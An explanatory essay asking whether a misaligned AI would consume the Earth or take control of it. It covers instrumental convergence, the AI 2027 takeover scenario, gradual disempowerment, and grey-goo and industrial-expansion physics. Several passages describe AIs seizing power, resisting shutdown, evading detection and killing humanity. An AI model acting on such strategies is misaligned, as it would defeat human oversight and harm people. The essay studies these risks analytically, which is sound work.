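# Would a misaligned AI consume the Earth or take control of it?

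## The outcomes being compared and how they overlap

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it can also steer the world effectively towards those goals, it is a misaligned optimiser. People who worry about such systems tend to imagine one of two outcomes. In one, the AI turns the planet's matter and energy into something else and leaves no room for people. In the other, it takes control and people survive under it, subjugated, pushed aside or confined.

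The idea of an AI consuming the planet is famous mainly because of a thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It kills people by using up the things they live on, which requires no malice.

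People disagree somewhat about what the story was meant to teach. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, many readers took it to be about people giving a machine the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also has a claim to the idea, says he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. The distinction matters for preventing the disaster but has little effect on what happens to the planet afterwards.

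According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. For example, an AI built to calculate digits of pi would have much the same reasons to gather matter and energy as one built to make paperclips.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which gives the thesis its standard wording, adds in a footnote that human beings may be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources for it. An AI that sees people as threats has a reason to take control, while one that sees them and their planet as raw material has a reason to consume them. An AI could have either reason without the other.

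### Power, matter and people

"Consume or control" mixes up three questions: who holds power, what happens to the Earth's matter, and what happens to people. Public discussion does the same. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that experts who quote a probability of "doom" may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society. Two experts can therefore quote the same probability for very different outcomes.

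The extreme answer to the question of power is takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. The term applies whatever they then do with that power, so a takeover leaves the other two questions open.

The most extreme outcome for the Earth's matter is planetary conversion, in which an AI turns the planet's matter, surface or energy flows to its own purposes so thoroughly that the natural environment is gone. Covering the surface with datacentres and solar panels and boiling off the oceans would qualify, even though the word "consume" suggests dismantling the planet down to its core. A world with ten times as many factories would not qualify if the Amazon survived. The usual route to planetary conversion is industrial expansion, the directed growth of factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves.

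The most extreme outcome for people is extinction, where every human being is dead. A less extreme outcome is subjugation, where people survive under the control of an AI that uses, confines or manages them. A third is displacement, where people lose income, influence and living space to AI systems without any open seizure of power.

Most combinations of answers are possible, and several have names or at least advocates:

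| Case | Who holds power | The Earth's matter | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental grey goo | Nobody | Converted | Almost certainly dead |
| Takeover, then conversion | AI systems | Converted | Dead, unless the AI makes an effort |
| Takeover without conversion | AI systems | Much as before | Confined, used or ignored |
| Displacement without a coup | Drifts towards AI systems | Anything from much as before to built over | Alive, with little influence and perhaps little food |
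| Converted Earth with survivors | AI systems | Converted | In shelters, or running as uploads |
| Extinction with the biosphere intact | AI systems, or nobody | Much as before | Dead |

Grey goo is the conversion of the planet by tiny self-replicating machines that turn biomass into copies of themselves. Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, prefers the term "global ecophagy". He traces the warning to *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, which describes artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and outcompete real ones. In the best-known version this happens by accident, but according to Encyclopedia.pub the original idea was of machines designed to do it, and popular retellings added the accident. The accidental version is the more interesting one for this comparison because the Earth is consumed without anybody taking control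 of it. If a misaligned optimiser released the replicators on purpose, they would be one of its weapons or construction methods, and the case would belong with takeover followed by conversion.

The paperclip story combines both outcomes, though retellings tend to leave out the takeover. Bostrom included it in his 2003 paper, where he wrote that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. It would have to do something like this to cover a planet with factories, because the work would take land, power and a long time without interruption, and would be very hard to hide.

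In AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of AI development, a misaligned AI takes control before it converts the Earth to its own use, because people would otherwise have resisted. It considers an open coup but decides against it, since people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it makes itself indispensable to the government. Its robot economy fills special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, until the only land left is under human control. By then the AI has so much control over governments and the media that it has little trouble getting permission to expand.

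An AI that takes control might not go on to consume the Earth, however. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt allows that AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, either because they have no use for it or because they dislike change. People would then live in a physically familiar world that they no longer controlled. The AI might put them to work, confine them or ignore them, and the last of these possibilities is the least discussed.

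Converting the Earth also doesn't determine whether people survive. Greenblatt notes that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing people in a shelter, or while scanning their brains and running them as software (uploads). Such an AI would have consumed the Earth by any ordinary standard without making humanity extinct.

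An AI could also kill humanity without consuming the Earth. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which all or almost all humans are killed, regardless of what happens to the planet. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill almost everyone and leave the forests standing. The LessWrong wiki page gives the toy example of an optimiser whose goal is to eliminate cancer, which would succeed at once if it vaporised every human. It would have no particular use for the planet afterwards.

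Displacement is the hardest outcome to fit to the three questions, because power doesn't pass from people to AI at any one moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Once AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep representing its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence policy and public opinion in its favour.

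Disempowerment can be relative, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, or absolute, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems could cause absolute disempowerment by outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. Carried far enough, that process would be planetary conversion without a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, which is unintentional and involves many AI systems, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive.

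*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power, finds that these scenarios all assume, explicitly or not, that technical progress continues without interruption during the process. That is a lot to assume, since the people losing power would have years to object. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, so people who try to use one of these to defend another find that the one they are relying on is already compromised. The reply makes the scenario more plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

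### Putting the overlap into numbers

Since conversion usually comes after takeover, asking whether takeover or conversion is more likely gives a nearly empty answer. If every conversion required a takeover, conversion could never be the more probable of the two, just as rain on a Tuesday can't be more probable than rain. The useful comparison is between conversion and takeover *without* conversion. The law of total probability separates the ways of getting to a converted planet:

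P(conversion) = P(takeover) × P(conversion given takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(conversion given no takeover)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 0.2, the chance of conversion given takeover is 0.3, and the chance of conversion given no takeover is 0.001. Then:

- conversion after a takeover has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06;
- conversion without a takeover has probability 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008;
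- conversion by either path therefore has probability 0.0608, or about 0.061;
- takeover without conversion has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

On these numbers, control without consumption is slightly more than twice as likely as consumption. Accidental grey goo and runaway displacement together make up less than one seventieth of the total probability of conversion.

When conversion without takeover is that rare, conversion is the likelier outcome only if P(conversion given takeover) exceeds one half. The probability of takeover drops out because it multiplies both sides. Somebody who puts takeover at 5% can therefore agree with somebody who puts it at 90% about which outcome is likelier, and agreeing on the probability of takeover wouldn't settle the question. Most of the argument has to be about what an AI would do after taking over.

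The one-half rule is an approximation. Write p for the chance of takeover and r for the chance of conversion without one. Then the exact threshold for P(conversion given takeover) is

1/2 − (1 − p) × r / (2p)

With the values above, this gives 0.498, or about one half. Someone who takes displacement seriously might raise r to 0.02, which lowers the threshold only to 0.46. The approximation fails for people who think takeover is extremely unlikely. If p and r are both 0.001, the threshold is 0.0005, and nearly all of the probability of conversion comes from accidents and drift, so a firm sceptic about takeover who still worries about a consumed Earth should worry about those.

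None of these figures is a probability of extinction. People can survive conversion, at least in shelters or as uploads, and can die without it, so estimates of conversion and extinction are not interchangeable.

### The date at which one looks

Each of these probabilities also needs a deadline, because an AI may gain control years before it converts the planet. If the deadline falls between the two events, the outcome counts as a takeover without conversion.

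In the AI 2027 scenario, whose dates are invented, AI takes control of the Earth first and consumes it later. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In 2029 they have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and they know that the AIs could overpower them. An observer that year would report control without consumption, and fairly comfortable control. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the few survivors. By 2035 it has rebuilt the Earth's surface as datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders, which an observer would report as planetary conversion. The date of the takeover itself is unclear, because the chapter with "Takeover" in its title covers 2030, more than two years after people lost their last real chance to keep control.

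P(conversion given takeover) cannot fall as the window lengthens. Suppose that in each year after a takeover there were a 1% chance that the AI began to convert the planet and went through with it. The cumulative chance would be about 10% after ten years, pass 50% after 69 years, and reach 95% after 300. With the same AI and the same yearly risk, which outcome is more likely would depend only on the length of the window. A constant yearly risk is probably the wrong model, though. An AI with stable goals will either begin fairly soon or have no reason to begin, so the length of the window matters much less after the first few decades. But an AI whose goals drift, or one that shares power with others whose plans change, would be closer to the constant-risk case.

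Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisations. These AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other human group controls them. He excludes power that the AIs gain by paying or trading with people, so long as they largely keep their side of the deals, which would rule out much displacement. He also excludes outcomes in which digital post-humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

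He defines extinction as every human in this universe being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts people as dead if they are uploaded without consenting and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, or if they are rewired without informed consent into extremely different people. Uploads that people agree to don't count as death. It also isn't extinction if people who could have carried on make an informed choice not to.

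This distinction affects how to classify the AI 2027 scenario, in which robots scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies for study or possible revival. Under Greenblatt's wording, this is extinction unless the AI revives some of those people within three centuries and they are content with what happened to them. The AI in the story also breeds human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. These presumably don't change the classification, since Greenblatt excludes human-like beings who don't really derive from anyone now living.

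His definitions cover power and people but not what happens to the Earth's matter, so conversion needs its own deadline. The same 300 years after takeover is a sensible choice. The AI in AI 2027 takes far less time, and if that pace is even roughly right, a planet still unconverted after 300 years would probably have survived because of the AI's goals rather than because the AI lacked time.

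## How a planet could be consumed: grey goo and self-replicating industry

Grey goo became famous through a calculation about doubling. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* quoted on the website English Gratis, Drexler imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself in 1,000 seconds. The two replicators would then build two more, and so on. After ten hours there would be over 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

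The arithmetic is right, since ten hours is 36 doublings and 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. But the bottle would limit this growth, because replicators need raw material, energy and somewhere to put their waste heat. Factories that build more factories have the same needs.

Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Drexler's warning to a wide readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a danger that bombs lack, because they can copy themselves. He had worried about nanotechnology in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a colleague told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he came to think that a breakthrough leading to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years.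 That period ended in 2020, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) tried to take back the accidental version of the story, calling it "an obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had just published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that don't copy themselves. Nobody would then have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler wished he had taught people to picture a desktop factory with a fan and rubber feet, which would stay in place like a printer.

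He said that physics does not rule out runaway replication. He worried about what people might choose to do with the technology while competing for money and military advantage. His reassurance therefore applies to accidents and ordinary commerce, but not to a misaligned optimiser that sets out to engineer replicators.

### How fast goo could spread

Freitas calculated the limits on grey goo in April 2000, the month Joy's essay appeared. He argued that the replicators would feed on living things rather than rock. Crustal rock contains about 320 parts per million of carbon, against about 230,000 in living matter. It also contains hardly any usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while the nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts. Biomass supplies both carbon and fuel. All of it together weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg,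 enough for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Even if grey goo consumed all the biomass on Earth, it would use less than a billionth of the planet's mass.

The smallest replicator that Freitas thought plausible has about 70 million atoms, weighs about as much as the smallest viable cell, and copies itself in about 100 seconds. He modelled the growth of the total mass as

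M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time. Getting from one replicator to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg takes about 76τ, which is a little over two hours. The formula assumes that every part starts work the moment it is ready. If each machine has to be complete before it can build another, the same growth takes 109 doublings and about three hours. For comparison, the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation, and they can digest only certain foods.

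Replicators also have to travel. Tiny machines drifting on the wind move at perhaps 10 metres per second, so they would need about a month to cover the globe from one release site. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites they would need six hours, and with a million sites about 40 minutes. A laboratory accident has only one release site, so grey goo could consume the planet within hours only if somebody distributed it widely first.

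Scarce elements slow replication, though not by enough to matter much. The designs Freitas examined contain about 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make replication take up to 41 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of two hours.

### Waste heat

Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product by straightforward methods releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. Plants and other living things release about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so 100 MJ isn't especially wasteful. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, using chemical steps that are almost perfectly reversible, but Freitas knew of no design that could do it.

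The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and the rate at which it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Freitas used a simple model in which an almost black Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and settles at 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. If goo warms the planet by 4 degrees, the planet radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of biomass at 100 MJ/kg releases 5 × 10²³ joules. Radiating that energy at the extra 10¹⁶ watts takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly the 20 months he reported.

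Goo that accepts a hotter planet can work faster. These are his minimum times for the last copying cycle, in which the population doubles for the final time:

| Mean surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The food boils above 100 °C, and wood can catch fire at around 230 °C. The machines also become less reliable as they get hotter. One nanoscale force sensor that Freitas described gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature and 16% at 1,000 kelvin.

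Earlier cycles also take time, because heat starts to slow the goo while there is still very little of it. If the planet may not exceed 27 °C, the limit begins to apply when the machines amount to 0.001% of the world's biomass. Freitas doubled the length of the last cycle to allow for this, which gave about seven months in the 27 °C case. The same doubling would turn his 20 months into more than three years. His figures are probably accurate to within a factor of a few, which is enough to support his conclusion that, with any chemistry people know how to design, grey goo takes weeks or months rather than hours.

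### Whether anyone could stop it

Infrared satellites would detect the heat from grey goo that replicated quickly, while slower replication would give people time to respond. Very slow goo may never consume the biosphere, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth.

Satellites could detect the heat from goo that took six months to eat the biosphere. Freitas calculated that the energy from burning the entire biosphere would warm the sea and land by only about 0.01 °C if it spread evenly through them, but he argued that the heat would build up where the replicators were feeding, because still air insulates well. At that speed, the goo would leave a difference of about 4 °C across a centimetre of air above it.

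His most worrying case is "grey dust" that would float in the air, run on sunlight and take its carbon from carbon dioxide rather than from living things. If we ignore the time it needs to spread, the dust could block out the sky completely two days after release, going from 1% dimming to full darkness in only three and a half hours. By then it would have used about 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. As a remedy, he proposed a net of carbon nanotubes covering the entire planet, carried by machines that don't replicate and launched from a million sites at 88 kg per site. Better dust monitors could give earlier warning, and the dust would stop growing exponentially once it began to shade itself.

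In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote Joy's complaint that any shield of this kind appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. They reply that a ban on the research would mostly stop responsible people from developing defences. Both points seem right. A planetary shield made of nanomachines is alarming, but people would still want one if somebody hostile had released grey dust.

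All of these defences depend on people being able to act on what they see and having control of the satellites and factories, but after a takeover they would control neither the satellites nor the factories.

### Whether anyone could build it

Critics of molecular manufacturing doubt that machines can place atoms precisely. Atoms stick to tools and to each other, heat makes them vibrate, and an arm built from atoms is bulky compared with the atom it has to hold. Defenders answer that living cells already build complicated molecules with great precision at room temperature. Cells prove that self-replication is possible, but not that a diamond-like machine could replicate ten times faster than a bacterium while consuming almost any material, as the two-hour version of grey goo requires.

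The historical record so far supports the critics. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to Joy's essay, recounts that when people in Silicon Valley began to take grey goo seriously, they soon found it harder to design than they had feared. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a self-replicating machine half a century earlier, and nobody had managed to build one.

Accidental grey goo looks even less likely. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five things that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny package: a way to move, a protective shell, a full set of blueprints with computers to read them, a digestive system for arbitrary chemicals, and the ability to build. A nanofactory needs tiny fabricators but doesn't have to integrate the rest, and its fabricators would stop working if removed. The Center concludes that developing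 molecular manufacturing carries no risk whatever of accidental grey goo. That is a strong claim about a technology that doesn't exist, but it is hard to see how anyone would combine all five by mistake. The Center worried more about blackmailers and hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

Accidental grey goo therefore adds very little to the probability that the Earth is converted. Deliberate goo might add more, if a misaligned optimiser could solve design problems that people haven't solved. But an AI trying to convert the planet wouldn't need working nanomachines.

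### Factories that build factories

Most people who now expect an AI to consume the Earth have industrial expansion in mind. This would use fairly familiar equipment, such as mines, smelters, power stations, chip plants and robots, but none of it would need human labour.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. The article argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. But there aren't very many robots yet for it to operate.

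Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How fast could robot production scale up* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and about 81,000 four-legged ones in 2025. Production of humanoids has been doubling every six months, compared with an average of about every three years for all kinds of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. At the recent pace, production would take two and a half years to reach that limit, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit.

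The wider industry is growing much more slowly. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* cites a forecast of 619,000 industrial robot installations in 2026. It also cites a consultancy's forecast that sales of automation equipment will grow by 6–7% a year for the rest of the decade. At that rate, sales would double in about 11 years. None of these numbers measures how fast a self-replicating industry would double, because people still build and install the robots. They mainly show how much faster than today's factories such an industry would have to grow to count as an "explosion".

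To see what sets the pace, imagine a complex of mines, power plants and factories that produces new equipment worth a fraction g of its existing equipment every year. If it reinvests everything, its doubling time is

ln 2 / g, or about 0.7 / g years.

An industry that reproduces 7% of itself a year doubles in ten years, and one that reproduces 70% a year doubles in one. To double every week, an industry would have to build the equivalent of its whole stock about 36 times a year.

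In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at the institute Forethought, nevertheless discuss weekly doubling as one possibility. They divide an industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories replicate on their own, and finally industry moves to atomically precise manufacturing. The last phase would use much the same technology as grey goo, but inside a factory, so the old argument about feasibility applies to it too.

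A rough energy budget shows why that phase matters. Suppose that building manufacturing equipment takes 100 MJ/kg, Freitas's figure for nanomachines. His assumption of 400 watts of sunlight per square metre for eight hours a day, collected at 30% efficiency, gives an average of 40 watts per square metre of solar collector. If a square metre of collector and its share of the factories, mines and robots weigh 10 kg, the collector needs about 290 days to gather the energy to copy them all. In a week it gathers enough to build about 240 grams.

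An industry that ran on sunlight and doubled every week would have to weigh less than a quarter of a kilogram per square metre of collector, including all its machinery. Per square metre, that is closer to the weight of kitchen foil than to that of a steelworks. Nuclear power would relax the limit, as would manufacturing methods that use less energy. On these figures, a doubling time of around a year seems within reach of heavy machinery, but doubling in a week probably needs either a very different energy source or something like the nanotechnology whose feasibility is in doubt.

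Growth would also slow as space filled up. Freitas and Merkle point out that exponential growth needs plentiful inputs, free disposal of waste, room to expand and a low rate of breakdown. If factories spread over a surface by building on adjoining land, only those at the edge have room to expand, and the total number of factories grows roughly with the square of time. An AI could delay this slowdown by starting in many places at once, but the last few doublings before industry covered the planet would still probably take longer than the earlier ones.

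### What would kill people first

Industrial expansion would make the Earth uninhabitable long before it used much of the planet's mass. Waste heat is the easiest cause to calculate, because Freitas's equation applies to factories as well as to goo. In 2000 he put 10 gigawatts at about 0.1% of humanity's power generation, which implies a total of about 10¹³ watts. The table starts from that total, and its figures are calculated from his equation. Today's higher power use would reduce the number of doublings in each row by up to about one.

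| Mean surface temperature | Extra heat (watts) | Doublings needed | Time if industry doubles every 3 years | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 27 °C | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 12.3 | 37 years | 12 years |
| 47 °C | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13.5 | 41 years | 14 years |
| 100 °C | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 15.2 | 46 years | 15 years |

It takes only about five doublings to go from a planet 4 degrees warmer than the model's starting point to one at the boiling point of water. People could live through the 4 degrees of warming, though many would suffer badly. At an average temperature of 47 °C, there would be no harvests and hardly anywhere a person could survive outdoors.

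The planet would take time to reach these equilibrium temperatures. Warming the whole ocean by one degree takes about 5.7 × 10²⁴ joules, so even 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of extra heat would take a year and a half to do it. The atmosphere can store far less heat and would warm by a degree every 12 hours if all the extra heat stayed there, so the ocean's slow warming would only partly protect people on land. The model leaves out the greenhouse effect, which makes the real Earth warmer.

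Solar-powered industry would add less heat than nuclear-powered industry, because most of the energy its panels collected would have warmed the Earth anyway. The greater danger is shade, since people would starve well before panels covered all the farmland. Under Freitas's assumptions, panels over all the land on Earth would produce about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 600 times the power humanity generated in 2000. Industry would reach that output in a little over nine doublings, about one doubling before nuclear-powered industry would warm the planet by 4 degrees.

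Mining is the slowest of the three, but it doesn't have to go deep to destroy farmland, which depends on soil. The top metre of all the continents contains about one part in 15 million of the Earth's mass. Freitas calculated that replicators that eat rock and run on sunlight ("grey lichens") would take at least 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of the land.

Digging up rock takes far less energy than processing it. Raising the top kilometre of all the continents to the surface would take about 2 × 10²⁴ joules, or four months of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Processing the same rock at 100 MJ/kg would take about 7,000 years of that sunlight. An AI would presumably pick out the useful ores and leave the rest in heaps, which would be just as bad for farming.

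### Boiling the oceans and taking the Earth apart

Building over a planet's surface, boiling its oceans and dismantling it require amounts of energy that differ by many orders of magnitude, though discussions of planetary conversion often move from one to the next as if they were similar undertakings.

To boil the oceans away, an AI would have to heat 1.36 × 10²¹ kg of water from about 4 °C to 100 °C and then turn it into steam. At 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree, the heating takes about 0.4 MJ/kg. Vaporizing the water takes another 2.26 MJ/kg, for a total of about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

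The steam would remain above the planet as an atmosphere. Throwing it into space takes at least g × R of energy per kilogram, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and R is the Earth's radius (6,370 km). That is about 62 MJ/kg, more than 20 times the energy needed to boil the water.

Taking the whole planet apart means lifting every piece of it away from all the others. For a ball of uniform density, the energy required is

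E = (3/5) × M × g × R

where M is the Earth's mass, 6 × 10²⁴ kg. This gives about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true value is slightly higher because the Earth's core is denser than its crust.

These numbers are easier to grasp as amounts of sunlight. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the Sun's whole output is about 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts. Again, everything in the table is arithmetic:

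| Task | Energy (joules) | In sunlight reaching the Earth | In the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning all living things | 10²³ | 7 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Processing the top metre of land at 100 MJ/kg | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7 years | 0.1 seconds |
| Boiling the oceans | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | about 650 years | about 10 seconds |
| Throwing the oceans into space | 8.5 × 10²⁸ | 15,000 years | 4 minutes |
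| Taking the Earth apart | 2.2 × 10³² | 40 million years | about a week |

An AI limited to the sunlight that falls on the Earth could convert the planet's surface but could not practically dismantle the planet. To do that, it would first have to collect a large share of the Sun's output in space. Growing to that scale from 10¹³ watts would take about 45 doublings, 30 more than it would take to heat the planet's surface to the boiling point of water. The collectors would block the Earth's sunlight unless the AI left a gap.

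The "week" in the last row is also misleading. If an AI used the Sun's whole output for the job and lost 1% of it as heat at the Earth's surface, the surface would reach about 19,000 kelvin, several times hotter than the Sun's surface and hot enough to vaporize the machinery. Spreading the work over 300 years with the same 1% loss gives about 1,700 kelvin. Freitas thought the limit for any reasonable nanomachine was near 2,070 kelvin, where sapphire softens, so even 300 years would leave little margin. Matter leaving the planet could carry away some of the heat, and the debris would have more area to radiate from, but a project lasting thousands of years seems more realistic than one lasting a week.

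An AI that wanted matter and energy would gain almost nothing from human bodies. Eight billion people at 70 kg each weigh about 6 × 10¹¹ kg, or one part in 10¹³ of the Earth's mass. The chemical energy in all of them is about equal to the sunlight that reaches the planet in half a minute. People would die because the AI was heating, shading or digging up the surface they live on.

### How an optimiser differs from goo

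Grey goo would consume living things because nothing else would give it carbon and energy as quickly. For an AI with power stations, living things would mostly be an obstacle. The entire biosphere contains as much energy as a week of sunlight, so an AI that planned to operate for more than a few months would get more energy by building solar panels than by burning forests.

Grey goo also cannot prepare for opposition, so the heat it gives off can reveal it to people who would try to stop it. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide that heat. Freitas's argument for early detection is therefore good evidence against accidental grey goo consuming the planet, but it is also another reason for an AI to seize power before building anything conspicuous.

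An AI could also choose how hot to let the planet get. Its computers would work better in the cold, so it might stop well short of boiling the seas, and it could move its most energy-intensive work into space. That would not necessarily help people, because if its equipment worked well on a planet with an average temperature of 47 °C, the AI would have no engineering reason to keep the planet cool enough for them.

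Even slow industrial growth could cover the land with panels or heat the surface to 47 °C within the 300 years after a takeover. Starting from the power use of 2000, covering the land takes a little over nine doublings, and heating the surface to 47 °C takes between 13 and 14. If industry doubled only every 11 years, as sales of automation equipment are forecast to do, that would take about 100 and 150 years respectively, although crowding would slow the last few doublings. At that pace, dismantling the planet might well take more than 300 years.

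Grey goo would replicate until it ran out of usable material or overheated, whereas an AI that had taken over could stop building factories whenever more of them no longer served its goals. Physical limits would allow the AI enough time and energy to convert the Earth's surface, so the probability that it would do so after a takeover depends mainly on those goals.

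## Why an indifferent optimiser takes resources

An AI could have a reason to consume the Earth even if none of its goals involved it. The idea probably goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the planet to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently.

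Versions of the story differ in scale. In Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits Minsky only tentatively, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. In a passage on Longterm Wiki, Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky described two subgoals far bigger than the goals they serve: an infant learns language to get a drink of water, and a machine might convert the resources of the universe into computers to complete some other task.

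### From a chess robot to a general argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) made this into a general argument, using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a conference talk the same year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) shortens the argument to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help, you should try to get more.

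Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced AIs to pursue their goals so single-mindedly. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could spend all your money travelling in circles without ending up anywhere better. To avoid such waste, an agent has to act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. He thought a self-improving AI would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them, including those nobody had yet exploited.

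An AI may face less pressure to be consistent than this argument suggests. Bostrom pointed out that an agent can tolerate some inconsistent beliefs, and save effort by doing so, if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who would exploit them. Consistency also doesn't determine what an agent wants, so a consistent AI could want to leave the Earth exactly as it is.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis explains why such an AI would still want resources, which are useful for a wide range of goals. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this, because an agent can do something useful without having a drive to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

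People hoard wealth largely for status, but Bostrom argued that an AI without a society would not necessarily stop at a modest amount. It could use additional resources to think faster, run for longer, keep backups or build defences. Expansion would also take few resources once an AI could build a space probe that copies itself, because one successful probe would eventually bring it a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to harvest everything else, because it could use those resources to defend the planet and to work out better plans for it.

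In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the resulting disaster "infrastructure profusion". EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines this as the transformation of large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom distinguished it from perverse instantiation, where an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers didn't intend. The Riemann hypothesis story is a pure case of infrastructure profusion, because the programmers did want a proof but didn't want the AI to use the planet to find it.

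The full argument needs five premises about the AI:

1. It chooses its actions by how well they serve some final goal.
2. It is indifferent, meaning that this goal doesn't depend at all on what happens to people or to the place where they live.
3. More matter and energy would help it achieve the goal, however much it already has.
4. The Earth's matter and energy are worth more to it than they cost to take, including the cost of overcoming resistance.
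5. It has the power to take them.

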